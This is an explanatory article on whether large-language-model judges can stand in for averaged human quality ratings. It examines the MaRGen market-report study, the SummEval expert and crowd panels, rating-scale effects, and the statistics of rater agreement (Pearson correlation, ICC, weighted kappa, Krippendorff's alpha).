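# Can a language model's score stand in for the average human rating of written quality?

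## What is being replaced, and a typical study that says it can be

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of general-purpose text generator behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score pieces of writing or pick the better of two. The model itself doesn't have to change. To get a score, a researcher gives it a report, describes what counts as good, asks for a number from 1 to 10 and reads the number off the reply. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines the method in nearly the same way, as a powerful model given judging instructions and applied to the output of other language models. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from 2023, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

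The reasons for using a model are mostly practical. A careful reader may need half an hour for a six-page report and will not agree to read five hundred of them, whereas a model can score them all overnight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists large-scale benchmarking, continuous monitoring and quick, cheap iteration among the benefits, but also lists systematic errors, such as sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the order in which two texts appear. Early results encouraged people to accept such errors in return for the benefits. The best-known result, cited in *DeepSurvey* (2026), is that strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

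The idea of using a machine's score in place of human ratings is much older than language models. In the 1960s the educational psychologist Ellis Page built a program that predicted teachers' average marks for school essays from features a computer could count, such as length. BLEU, an automatic score for machine translation, appeared in 2002. BLEU and ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, measure how many words a text shares with a reference text written by a person. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes the later move from such measures to LLM judges. People still defend machine scoring much as they did sixty years ago, on the grounds that the machine's scores rise and fall with people's scores.

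LLM judges have since spread quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% reported checking the judge against people. Over the whole period, 679 papers used an LLM judge, and 254 of them (37%) explicitly compared it with human ratings.

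### The terms of the comparison

An *item* is one piece of writing to be rated, such as a report. The *panel* is the group of people who rate the items, and an item's *average human rating* is the mean of their scores for it. Raters may score separate *quality dimensions*, such as clarity or originality, or they may give the whole piece a single score for *overall quality*. Overall quality need not equal the mean of the dimension scores, since a reader may feel that one well-supported insight makes up for a lot of clumsy prose.

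An average human rating is an average over particular people. The mean of two raters is a rough estimate of the mean that a much larger group of similar readers would give. People who want to replace human raters usually want a substitute for the larger group's mean, but they can only check the model's scores against those of the few people who did the rating.

The usual tool for the comparison is *Pearson's correlation*, written *r*. Call the average human rating of item *i* $x_i$ and the judge's score $y_i$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ over all items. Then

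$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The value runs from -1 to 1. It is 1 when the judge's scores lie on a rising straight line against the human ones, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. Here is an invented example with five reports:

| Report | Average human rating | Judge's score | Human rating minus its mean (5) | Judge's score minus its mean (7.5) | Product |
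|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7.50 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 7.25 | -1 | -0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 5 | 7.00 | 0 | -0.50 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | 7 | 8.00 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 1.5. The squared differences add up to 10 for the human ratings and 0.625 for the judge, and the square root of 10 × 0.625 is 2.5, so *r* = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The judge ranked the two best reports correctly but reversed the order of the other three, so it ordered seven of the ten possible pairs as the panel did.

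The judge in this example also scored every report between 7 and 8, while the panel's scores ranged from 3 to 7. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, so *r* would stay at 0.6 if we added two points to every judge score or halved the distances between them. The closeness of the judge's scores to the panel's is called *absolute agreement*, and measuring it requires a different statistic.

Two further terms, *reliability* and *validity*, come from the theory of measurement in the social sciences. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur with another panel of the same kind. If a second panel would rank the reports quite differently, the first panel's ratings depend heavily on chance and their reliability is low. Validity is whether the ratings measure the quality one cares about. If all the raters reward length, their ratings will agree and so be reliable,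 but they will be valid only if longer reports are better.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to LLM judges and argues that enthusiasm for them has outpaced scrutiny. It examines four assumptions behind their use: that the judge is a proxy for human judgement, is a capable evaluator, scales, and saves money. A *proxy* is a measure used in place of the one that matters. A correlation with the average human rating is evidence for the first assumption, but it doesn't test whether the panel's ratings are themselves a good proxy for the quality of the writing.

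### Three uses of a judge's scores

A respectable correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings supports some uses of the judge better than others. The most direct use is ranking single items, for example to find the good reports in a set of twenty. A correlation across items is evidence about how well the judge can do this, provided that the new items resemble the ones used to check it.

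To compare two systems, a researcher can compare the judge's mean score for a hundred reports from system A with its mean score for a hundred reports from system B. Random errors on single reports largely cancel out in a mean, so a judge whose scores correlate only modestly with human ratings may still get the comparison right, but a constant bias towards one system remains. Suppose readers rate A half a point above B, and the judge gives every report from B one point too many, perhaps because B writes longer reports. The judge still ranks the reports within each system equally well, but it scores B half a point above A. To rule this out, people have to rate output from several systems, and the gaps between the judge's means have to match the gaps between the human means.

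A judge can also be used to choose or improve outputs. A program may write ten drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or revise one draft until its score goes up. Both procedures select for high scores, so they will produce some texts that the judge overrates as well as some that are good. The useful evidence here is a comparison of human ratings for the chosen or revised texts with human ratings for the lower-scoring drafts.

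### The MaRGen study

*MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains all three uses and one check. The team, from two Japanese research institutes and Amazon's Tokyo office, wanted to automate the market research a consultant would do for a company selling on Amazon. They presented the work at a workshop on language models in e-commerce in August 2025.

Their system, the Market Report Generator, divides the work among several "agents", which are all a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under different prompts. A Researcher sends four to eight queries to a database of Amazon orders and summarizes what it finds. A Retriever can supply the Researcher with examples of reasoning taken from Amazon consultants' slides. A Writer turns the findings into an illustrated PDF. A Reviewer scores the draft for clarity and layout and asks for changes, and a Judge picks the best of several finished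 reports. A six-page report takes seven minutes to produce and costs about a dollar.

Before using the model's scores to guide this process, Koshkin and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust them as a proxy for human judgement. One earlier group had claimed that a language model agreed with people about scientific papers better than people agreed with one another, but another had found such models poorly calibrated for judging free-form text. So the team tried two methods on the same 20 final reports.

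In *individual scoring*, the judge saw one report at a time and rated statements about it from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 10 ("strongly agree"). Five statements covered dimensions of quality: whether the report goes beyond basic analysis (non-triviality), whether the data support the conclusions (justification), whether it is well organised and easy to follow (clarity), whether the recommendations are specific, measurable and feasible (feasibility), and whether it considers several perspectives and risks (balance). A sixth score measured overall quality, and the instructions allowed it to differ from the mean of the other five. The results include this overall score, but the individual scoring prompt in the paper's appendix contains the five dimension statements and no request for an overall score.

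In *pairwise scoring*, the judge saw two reports, wrote a review of both and named a winner or a draw. A win counted as 1, a loss as -1 and a draw as 0. The team repeated each comparison several times and averaged the results, first over the repeats and then over the opponents:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{ijk}$$

Here $M_{ijk}$ is the result for report *i* against report *j* on repeat *k*, *N* is the number of reports, and *K* is the number of repeats. A report's comparison with itself counts as 0. With 20 reports and one repeat, a report that won 12 comparisons, lost 5 and drew 2 would get 7/20, or 0.35.

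Two human reviewers each scored all 20 reports once, on the same five dimensions and on overall quality, and the team averaged their scores. The abstract and the conclusion call these reviewers experts, but the paper does not describe their background or how the team found them. It also does not mention whether they had the instructions behind each report and the full history of the research, both of which the individual prompt gave the judge.

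Studies in this field often use two raters, but twenty items is a small sample. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers from computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Among the papers that gave the figures, the most common number of raters was three (32%), followed by two (20%), and the median number of rated samples was 170, with a range of 10 to 23,040. None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many items a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

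The 20 reports also came from the same prompts and differed only because their research histories differed slightly. Koshkin and colleagues expect reports made this way to be mostly similar. The check therefore tested whether the judge could tell similar reports apart, which is hard, but not whether it could compare a strong report with one by a different author or on a different brief. Since one model wrote all the reports, any bias the judge had toward its own style would have raised every score equally and left the correlation unchanged.

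### What the scores showed

The main result is a correlation of 0.60 between the pairwise judge scores and the average human rating of overall quality, with a p-value of 0.0051. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the two sets of scores were unrelated. A value this low is good evidence of some relation, but much weaker evidence that the correlation is as strong as 0.6, because with twenty items the true value could lie anywhere in a wide range.

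The appendix gives the correlations for every dimension and for both methods:

| Human rating | *r* with pairwise judge scores | *r* with individual judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.60 (p = 0.0051) | 0.30 (p = 0.2060) |
| Mean of the five dimensions | 0.51 (p = 0.0208) | 0.33 (p = 0.1526) |
| Non-triviality | 0.49 (p = 0.0274) | 0.37 (p = 0.1077) |
| Justification | 0.60 (p = 0.0049) | 0.18 (p = 0.4503) |
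| Clarity | 0.04 (p = 0.8785) | 0.16 (p = 0.4967) |
| Feasibility | 0.29 (p = 0.2068) | 0.20 (p = 0.4002) |
| Balance | 0.53 (p = 0.0157) | 0.13 (p = 0.5737) |

The 0.6 correlation came from only one of the two scoring methods. With individual scoring, the same model on the same reports reached 0.30 for overall quality, and none of the correlations in that column has a p-value below 0.05. The correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.43 (p = 0.0585). Koshkin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is fairly consistent in how it perceives quality, but that reading is generous because this correlation also misses the 0.05 threshold.

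They prefer the pairwise scores because the individual ones bunched together between 6.5 and 8.25, and so may not reflect some of the real differences in quality. The human averages spread much further, on an axis that runs from 2 to 8. This reason is sensible, but they tried both methods on the same twenty reports and based the abstract's claim of alignment with experts on the one with the higher correlation.

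The pairwise figures for single dimensions are hard to interpret. The printed pairwise prompt has the model pick one winner per pair, and the paper does not explain how this produced separate scores for clarity or feasibility, though a caption mentions judge scores on each of the five dimensions. Quite possibly every figure in the pairwise column compares the same judge score with a different human rating. If so, the 0.04 for clarity would mean that reports people found clear were no more likely to win. It would not show whether the model can recognise clarity when asked. The individual prompt did have the model judge clarity, and the correlation there was 0.16.

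The appendix also reports how far the two reviewers agreed with each other. Many studies leave this out, and only about half of the papers with more than one rater that Mei and colleagues read reported it. The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.53 (p = 0.0167), and the means of their five dimension scores at 0.71 (p = 0.0004). The judge's 0.60 cannot be compared directly with the reviewers' 0.53, because the judge was measured against the average of the two reviewers, which is a steadier target than either one alone. The higher number therefore does not show that the judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other. On the mean of the five dimensions, the judge's correlation was lower, at 0.51 against 0.71 between the reviewers.

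### From a correlation to a working judge

Koshkin and colleagues conclude that "automated evaluation can serve as a reliable proxy for human judgment" and that this makes efficient quality control at scale possible. In their limitations section, they restrict the claim to the dimensions of quality they defined and say they have not tested whether MaRGen's reports are as good as reports written by people. They also discuss the accuracy of the data analysis, pointing out that users can inspect every database query and describing a preliminary agent that double-checks the numbers. They do not list the size of the sample, the size of the panel or the weak figures for clarity and feasibility as limitations.

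The team then used the model's scores in all three ways. For choosing outputs, MaRGen writes several reports from the same prompt and returns the one that the Judge ranks highest. This use fits the check most closely because the candidates, like the 20 rated reports, came from the same prompt. However, no one rated the chosen reports against the rejected ones to measure any improvement.

To compare systems, the team picked five companies at random and generated 20 reports for each, ten with the Retriever's examples of consultants' reasoning and ten without. The model then compared the reports in pairs. By the paper's count, reports with the examples won 157 times and lost 56 times against reports without them. The team concludes from this that the Retriever significantly improves quality. The panel was not involved in this comparison. The count would look the same if the examples only made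 the reports sound like a consultant's and the model happened to reward that.

The Reviewer's job is to improve outputs. Its scores for first drafts averaged about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and rose to a perfect 10 within four rounds. Because a model may raise its score simply because it expects a revision to be better than the previous draft, the team had the model compare versions of the same report without knowing which round each came from. First drafts lost to later versions 98% to 100% of the time. Comparisons among the later versions were less consistent. Round 2 beat round 1 in 74% of comparisons and round 3 beat round 2 in 60%, but round 3 beat round 1 in only 47%. The paper's summary, that the model consistently judges later revisions as better, holds for the first revision but is doubtful for the rest.

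The only evidence that revision helps, apart from what the team calls a brief human inspection, comes from the model that did the revising. The Reviewer also uses clarity and layout to guide revision. The two human reviewers never scored layout, and the model's individual clarity scores were almost unrelated to theirs.

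## Choosing the human raters and the rating scale

Koshkin and colleagues describe their check as comparing the model's judgement with that of "an average human". That average came from two people. Other raters, instructions or scales could have produced different averages for the same reports, and so a different correlation with the model's scores.

### Experts, intended readers or crowdworkers

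*SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people work with, treats domain experts and intended users as separate groups of evaluators. For a tutoring program, a teacher is an expert and a student is a user. For a market report, a consultant can tell whether the analysis is sound, while a manager at the client company knows whether the advice made sense and was worth acting on. The two could easily disagree about clarity without either being wrong. The panel should include clients if the judge's scores are supposed to predict what clients will think.

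Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are often neither experts nor intended readers. Their main attraction is speed. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) mentions a team that collected 7,000 ratings from them in a day. But they can do badly at work that needs close reading. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating long summaries, describes a trial in which people looked for errors that researchers had planted in summaries. On a yes-or-no task where random guessing would get 50% right, crowdworkers with good approval records got 62% and freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%. The freelancers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance).

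Researchers use "expert" to mean different things. *LongEval* found that the experts in papers on long summaries were often graduate students. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written investment research, eight domain experts rated the reports. Researchers should therefore state what their experts know about, since an expert on summaries may know little about finance.

The best-documented pair of rating panels, one of experts and one of crowdworkers, comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a collection of rated news summaries released for testing automatic scores. It contains 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. Three experts rated all the summaries, and five crowdworkers rated each one. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The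 crowdworkers were recruited from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and were paid about $12 an hour. Both groups had the same instructions and rated coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0.

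### How many raters, and who rates what

Averaging several people's scores reduces the effect of any one person's tastes and bad days, but each added rater helps less than the one before. Suppose individual ratings of a text have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the average rating that all such readers would give. If the raters' errors are independent, the mean of *k* ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5/√*k*, which is about 1.1 points for two raters, 0.7 for five and 0.5 for ten. An error of one point matters little when essays range from 2 to 9, but it can change the order of twenty reports of similar quality.

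Most studies use only a few raters. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers and found a median of three evaluators, with 62% of the papers using between one and five. Two raters are too few for some purposes, even if their ratings are precise, because a formal test of whether a model may replace a human rater usually needs at least three.

Adding more raters of the same kind won't remove a preference they all share. If consultants like reports that sound as if a consultant wrote them, that style will raise the average rating from a hundred consultants as much as the average from two.

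Differences in leniency can also distort the averages when different people rate different items. Suppose a lenient rater scores ten reports and a harsh one scores another ten, and the lenient rater gives two points more for the same quality. The first ten will then average two points higher even if the two sets are equally well written. If both people score all twenty, the leniency raises every average by the same amount and doesn't affect the correlation with the judge. The MaRGen study avoided the problem by having the same people rate every item. In larger studies, where nobody may have time to read everything, researchers can assign items to raters at random, make sure that the raters' sets overlap, and adjust for each person's leniency.

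### Independent ratings and shared instructions

Averaging assumes that raters make their errors independently. Discussion breaks that assumption, though it also catches slips. The three SummEval experts rated in two rounds. If two of them were within a point of each other and the third was more than two points from at least one of them, the third rechecked that score in the second round. If scores were more than two points apart with no clear outlier, all three rechecked theirs. The experts could see one another's first-round scores while rechecking. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers, who had a single round, reached 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' first-round agreement.

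Some of that rise must come from corrected mistakes and some from raters moving towards their colleagues' scores, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. We can't tell from the final scores how much each contributed. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) used a similar procedure for summaries of product reviews, in which three raters discussed scores that were two or more points apart. Discussion is reasonable if the aim is the best available score for each item, but agreement calculated afterwards overstates how well a new panel would reproduce the scores. It is better to collect and save independent ratings before any discussion, and report agreement from those.

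The judge and the panel should work from the same instructions and see the same material, though they may still apply the same wording differently. SummEval's definition of fluency asks for no formatping problems or capitalization errors, but its summaries are entirely in lower case. The experts evidently ignored this, since their median fluency score was a perfect 5 for 86% of the summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same definition and added their own scoring guide. Gemma 3 matched the experts' fluency score on only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because the models scored lower. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their guide contributed by penalizing the missing capitals. Having the panel and the judge both rate a few items before the main study would probably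 expose a mismatch like this.

### One judge, two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, asked how the split between SummEval's panels affects an LLM judge's apparent quality. Narayanan had one model score all 1,600 summaries once on each dimension, then compared those scores separately with the experts' averages and the crowd's averages, so that only the panel varied. The main judge was Qwen2.5-Instruct with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

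| Dimension | Judge and experts (*r*) | Judge and crowd (*r*) | Experts and crowd (*r*) | One crowdworker and the other four (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The model would seem a decent judge if we had only the expert ratings, but we would reject it if we had only the crowd ratings. The gap between the first two columns is far too large to be due to chance. Even for fluency, where the gap is smallest, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.47.

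The crowdworkers' ratings agreed with one another, so careless answering doesn't explain why the model's scores barely correlated with them. The estimated reliability of the crowd's average was 0.82 to 0.83 on every dimension, against 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. The experts' averages predicted the crowd's no better than the model did, so the model being a weak judge doesn't explain it either. Narayanan also ran six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The mean correlation with the experts rose with size from 0.13 to 0.55, with some dips, while the mean correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

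A further check asks what each panel's scores respond to. It uses *eta squared*, the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups of items:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of summary *i*, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the scores, and group *g* has $n_g$ summaries with mean score $\bar{x}_g$. If the groups are the 16 systems and a panel thinks some systems write better than others, the group means spread out and eta squared rises. Scores with no connection to the systems would still give an eta squared of about 0.009 by chance.

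The experts' scores gave 0.18 to 0.34, depending on the dimension, and the judge's gave 0.32 to 0.45. The crowd's gave 0.006 to 0.012, indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who ranked the 16 systems by their crowd averages would therefore be ranking noise, even though the usual reliability figures look good. When grouped by source article, the crowd's scores gave 0.11 to 0.16, compared with about 0.06 expected by chance, so they did depend somewhat on which article was being summarized.

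Narayanan also tested Fabbri and colleagues' suggestion that crowdworkers let one overall impression influence their ratings on all four dimensions. If so, the crowd's overall scores should at least follow the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07. Summary length didn't explain the crowd's ratings either.

The result comes from only one dataset, and an audit of 13 collections of human ratings found no other that allowed the same check on single items. The judges came from one model family and used one prompt template, whose criteria paraphrased the annotators' instructions. The model family is less of a concern because, on the same summaries, Haldar and colleagues' Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 judges also agreed much more with the experts than with the crowd on every dimension except fluency. The two panels' procedures also differed, since only the experts had a second round, and the cause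 of the split remains unknown. Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts are right or that crowdworkers are poor raters.

The five crowdworkers agreed strongly with one another, but differences between systems and between articles account for only a small part of that agreement. The rest concerns individual summaries, and neither the experts' ratings nor the judge's scores reflect it. This pattern would appear if each set of crowd ratings had at some stage been attached to the wrong summary of the same article. That is a conjecture, and it is worth checking before anyone builds a theory on these ratings. Narayanan confirmed that the files reproduce the published agreement figures, but such a mix-up would not change those figures. Whether or not it happened, the panel's high reliability did not show that its average was a sensible target for the judge.

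### The rating scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the range of a rating scale affects how well people and models agree. Twelve graduate students each scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with at least a week between sessions. The items came in equal numbers from six test sets, including SummEval. Six language models also scored the items on all three scales. Scores could include fractions, such as 3.7 on the 0 to 5 scale.

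The table uses the intraclass correlation to compare the students' mean ratings with the models' mean ratings. This correlation reflects absolute agreement, so it falls if one group scores consistently higher than the other or if the two groups rank the items differently.

| Scale | All 150 items | News summaries (25 items) | Open-ended chatbot answers (25 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
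| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall and 0 to 10 did worst, but 0 to 10 did best on the chatbot answers. The differences between scales are also small compared with other sources of variation. When Li and colleagues changed the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, the agreement of one model, Llama, on the 0 to 10 scale varied from 0.69 to 0.75, a wider range than the overall gap between the best and worst scales. Still, 0 to 5 beat 0 to 10 at all four settings for both models they tried. However, those comparisons all reused the same human ratings, which may partly explain why 0 to 10 did worse. The six men agreed with one another less on the 0 to 10 scale (0.84) than on the other two (about 0.90), while the six women's agreement barely changed. One poor round of rating sessions could produce that pattern.

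The MaRGen reviewers used a scale from 1 to 10, which this study did not test. The nearest scale tested came last, which is a reason to try a shorter one in a pilot but a weak reason to distrust a finished study. The choice of scale also matters less for MaRGen's main result than for most. That result is a Pearson correlation, so it would not fall if the model scored every report higher or lower than people did by the same amount. The judge's scores came from wins and losses, so only the people used the 1 to 10 scale, and the students in Li's study were about equally reliable as a panel on all three scales. A likelier weakness is that MaRGen's instructions define only the two ends of the scale, so one reviewer may give a decent report a 5 and another a 7. A short description of each level would reduce this inconsistency, and it is easier to write descriptions for five levels than for ten.

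A model judge should keep the same rating scale after it has been checked against human ratings, because evidence about its scores from 1 to 10 may not apply when it scores from 1 to 5. On news summaries, Mistral's scores on the three scales agreed with each other at only 0.60, though Gemini's reached 0.90.

### What two reviewers can represent

Two reviewers drawn from a known group, such as consultants who write market reports, give a rough first estimate of that group's view. The two MaRGen reviewers don't, because readers don't know which group they came from. Their scores correlate, so they share some standard, but SummEval's crowdworkers also shared one. When the two reviewers differ by three points on a report, the data don't show which of them is unusual. The check on systems isn't available either, because one system wrote all 20 reports. A second panel would help more than further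 analysis of the first. Each new reviewer would need about ten hours, at half an hour per report, and three Amazon sellers would show whether the intended readers judge quality the way the original pair did.

Published studies often leave out details readers need to judge the panel. *LongEval* found that 16 of 43 papers on long summaries did not say what kind of raters they used, and a 2022 survey cited in *A Critical Look* found that only 7 of 71 papers on summarization described any quality control. Good reporting templates exist. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for recording the details of a human evaluation, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of it before they start. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) adds questions specific to LLM judges, such as who the evaluation is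 for.

For a check like MaRGen's, one paragraph would be enough to describe the raters and the scale. It should cover who the raters were, how the team found them, what they knew about the subject and whether they resemble the intended readers. It should state how many people rated each item, whether everyone rated everything and whether anyone saw another person's scores, and include the instructions and the scale. The team should also release each rater's scores separately. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling the ratings of people who disagree often makes a model judge appear to match or surpass human raters, and readers can't check for this with only the averages.

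## Measuring how far the human raters agree, and the limit this sets

When two readers score the same reports very differently, their average is unreliable, which limits how strongly even a perfect judge's scores can be expected to correlate with it. The two MaRGen reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.53, which is enough to estimate that limit roughly and compare the judge's correlation of 0.60 with it. The estimate requires a suitable measure of agreement, because the common ones can give very different values for the same ratings.

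### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the items rather than between the raters. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, described six versions and applied them all to one small example, in which four people scored six items. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the scores:

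| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The raters order the items similarly. All four give item 5 their highest score, though rater 3 ties it with item 3. But they use the scale very differently, with rater 1 averaging 7.67 and rater 2 only 2.50.

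A two-way analysis of variance, which any statistics package can run, separates the two patterns. It produces a mean square for items (11.24 here), one for raters (32.49) and one for whatever is left over (1.02). With *n* items and *k* raters, these give three variances:

$$\sigma^2_{item} = \frac{MS_{item} - MS_{rest}}{k} = 2.56 \qquad \sigma^2_{rater} = \frac{MS_{rater} - MS_{rest}}{n} = 5.24 \qquad \sigma^2_{rest} = MS_{rest} = 1.02$$

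The rater variance measures differences in leniency. The remainder combines each rater's particular reaction to particular items with plain carelessness, and a single score per rater and item cannot separate those. The two main versions of the ICC differ only in whether leniency counts as error:

$$ICC_{consistency} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{item} + \sigma^2_{rest}/k} \qquad ICC_{agreement} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{item} + (\sigma^2_{rater} + \sigma^2_{rest})/k}$$

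These are the values for the mean of *k* raters. Putting *k* = 1 gives the value for a single rater. A further version is for studies in which every item has its own set of raters, so that nobody can tell a lenient rater from a good item. Shrout and Fleiss got these results:

| Version | One rater | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Different raters for each item | 0.17 | 0.44 |

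The intraclass correlation of these 24 numbers ranges from 0.17 to 0.91 depending on the version used, so readers learn very little from a reported value if the version isn't named.

For a check like MaRGen's, consistency is the right choice, because leniency doesn't affect the correlation when everyone rates every report. Shrout and Fleiss make this argument against a colleague who held that only absolute agreement should count as reliability. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) also recommends consistency for correlations and rankings, and absolute agreement when the score itself matters, as with a pass mark. It also gives a formula for panels that overlap only in part, where leniency can change the ranking. The formula counts a portion of the leniency as error, and that portion grows as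 the overlap shrinks.

Software usually also asks whether the raters are "fixed" (the only ones of interest) or "random" (a sample from a larger group). Shrout and Fleiss paired consistency with fixed raters. Ten Hove and colleagues object that researchers should rarely treat raters as fixed, because they nearly always want to draw conclusions about other raters too. Koo and Li (2016) point out in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that both settings give the same formula and number, so in practice the dispute is about what researchers may claim.

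The choice between calculating reliability for one rater and for the mean of several has larger consequences. Shrout and Fleiss describe a psychologist who had 30 observers rate the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. She reported the reliability of the mean ratings, which was 0.90, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. The language model's scores are compared with the average human rating, so the reliability of the mean is the relevant figure, but it is good practice to report both.

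Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. They apply these labels to the whole 95% confidence interval, not the single estimate, and advise using at least 30 varied items and three raters. (Their table's formula for different raters per item mistakenly has *k* + 1 where Shrout and Fleiss have *k* - 1.) They also warn that a low ICC can mean that the items were alike. This probably affects MaRGen, whose two reviewers would likely agree better on a more varied set of reports.

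### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Many papers on language models report kappa or alpha instead. Both compare the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement one would expect by chance.

*Weighted kappa* is for two raters who use a small number of ordered categories, such as whole scores from 1 to 5:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, o_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, e_{ab}}$$

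Here $o_{ab}$ is the share of items that got score *a* from one rater and *b* from the other. The expected share $e_{ab}$ is the share of items the first rater scores *a* times the share the second scores *b*. The weight $w_{ab}$ sets how much each disagreement counts. It is usually $(a-b)^2$, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Unweighted kappa counts both disagreements equally, so it is a poor choice for quality scores.

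*Krippendorff's alpha* copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. Replacing the squared difference with another measure of distance adapts alpha to ordered categories or unordered labels.

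Alpha and kappa are not well suited to finding the limit on a correlation, because both fall when one rater is harsher than another. On Shrout and Fleiss's ratings, alpha is only 0.15, although the consistency ICC for a single rater is 0.71. The panel's average orders the items quite dependably, but a reader who saw only the alpha would think the panel almost useless. Alpha and kappa are more useful when the scores themselves have to match.

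### When nearly everything gets the same score

Lopsided scores can push alpha and kappa down to zero even when raters nearly always agree. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes an extreme case from MT-Bench, a set of questions on which people picked the better of two chatbots' answers. On 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, the human raters were unanimous. GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with them 85% of the time, yet the alpha between GPT-4 and the human raters was -0.05.

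People preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of these comparisons, and so did the judge. Two raters who each pick GPT-3.5 at random 92% of the time will agree on about 0.92², or 85%, of the comparisons, so the judge's 85% agreement with people was no better than chance. If each chatbot had won half the comparisons, the same agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

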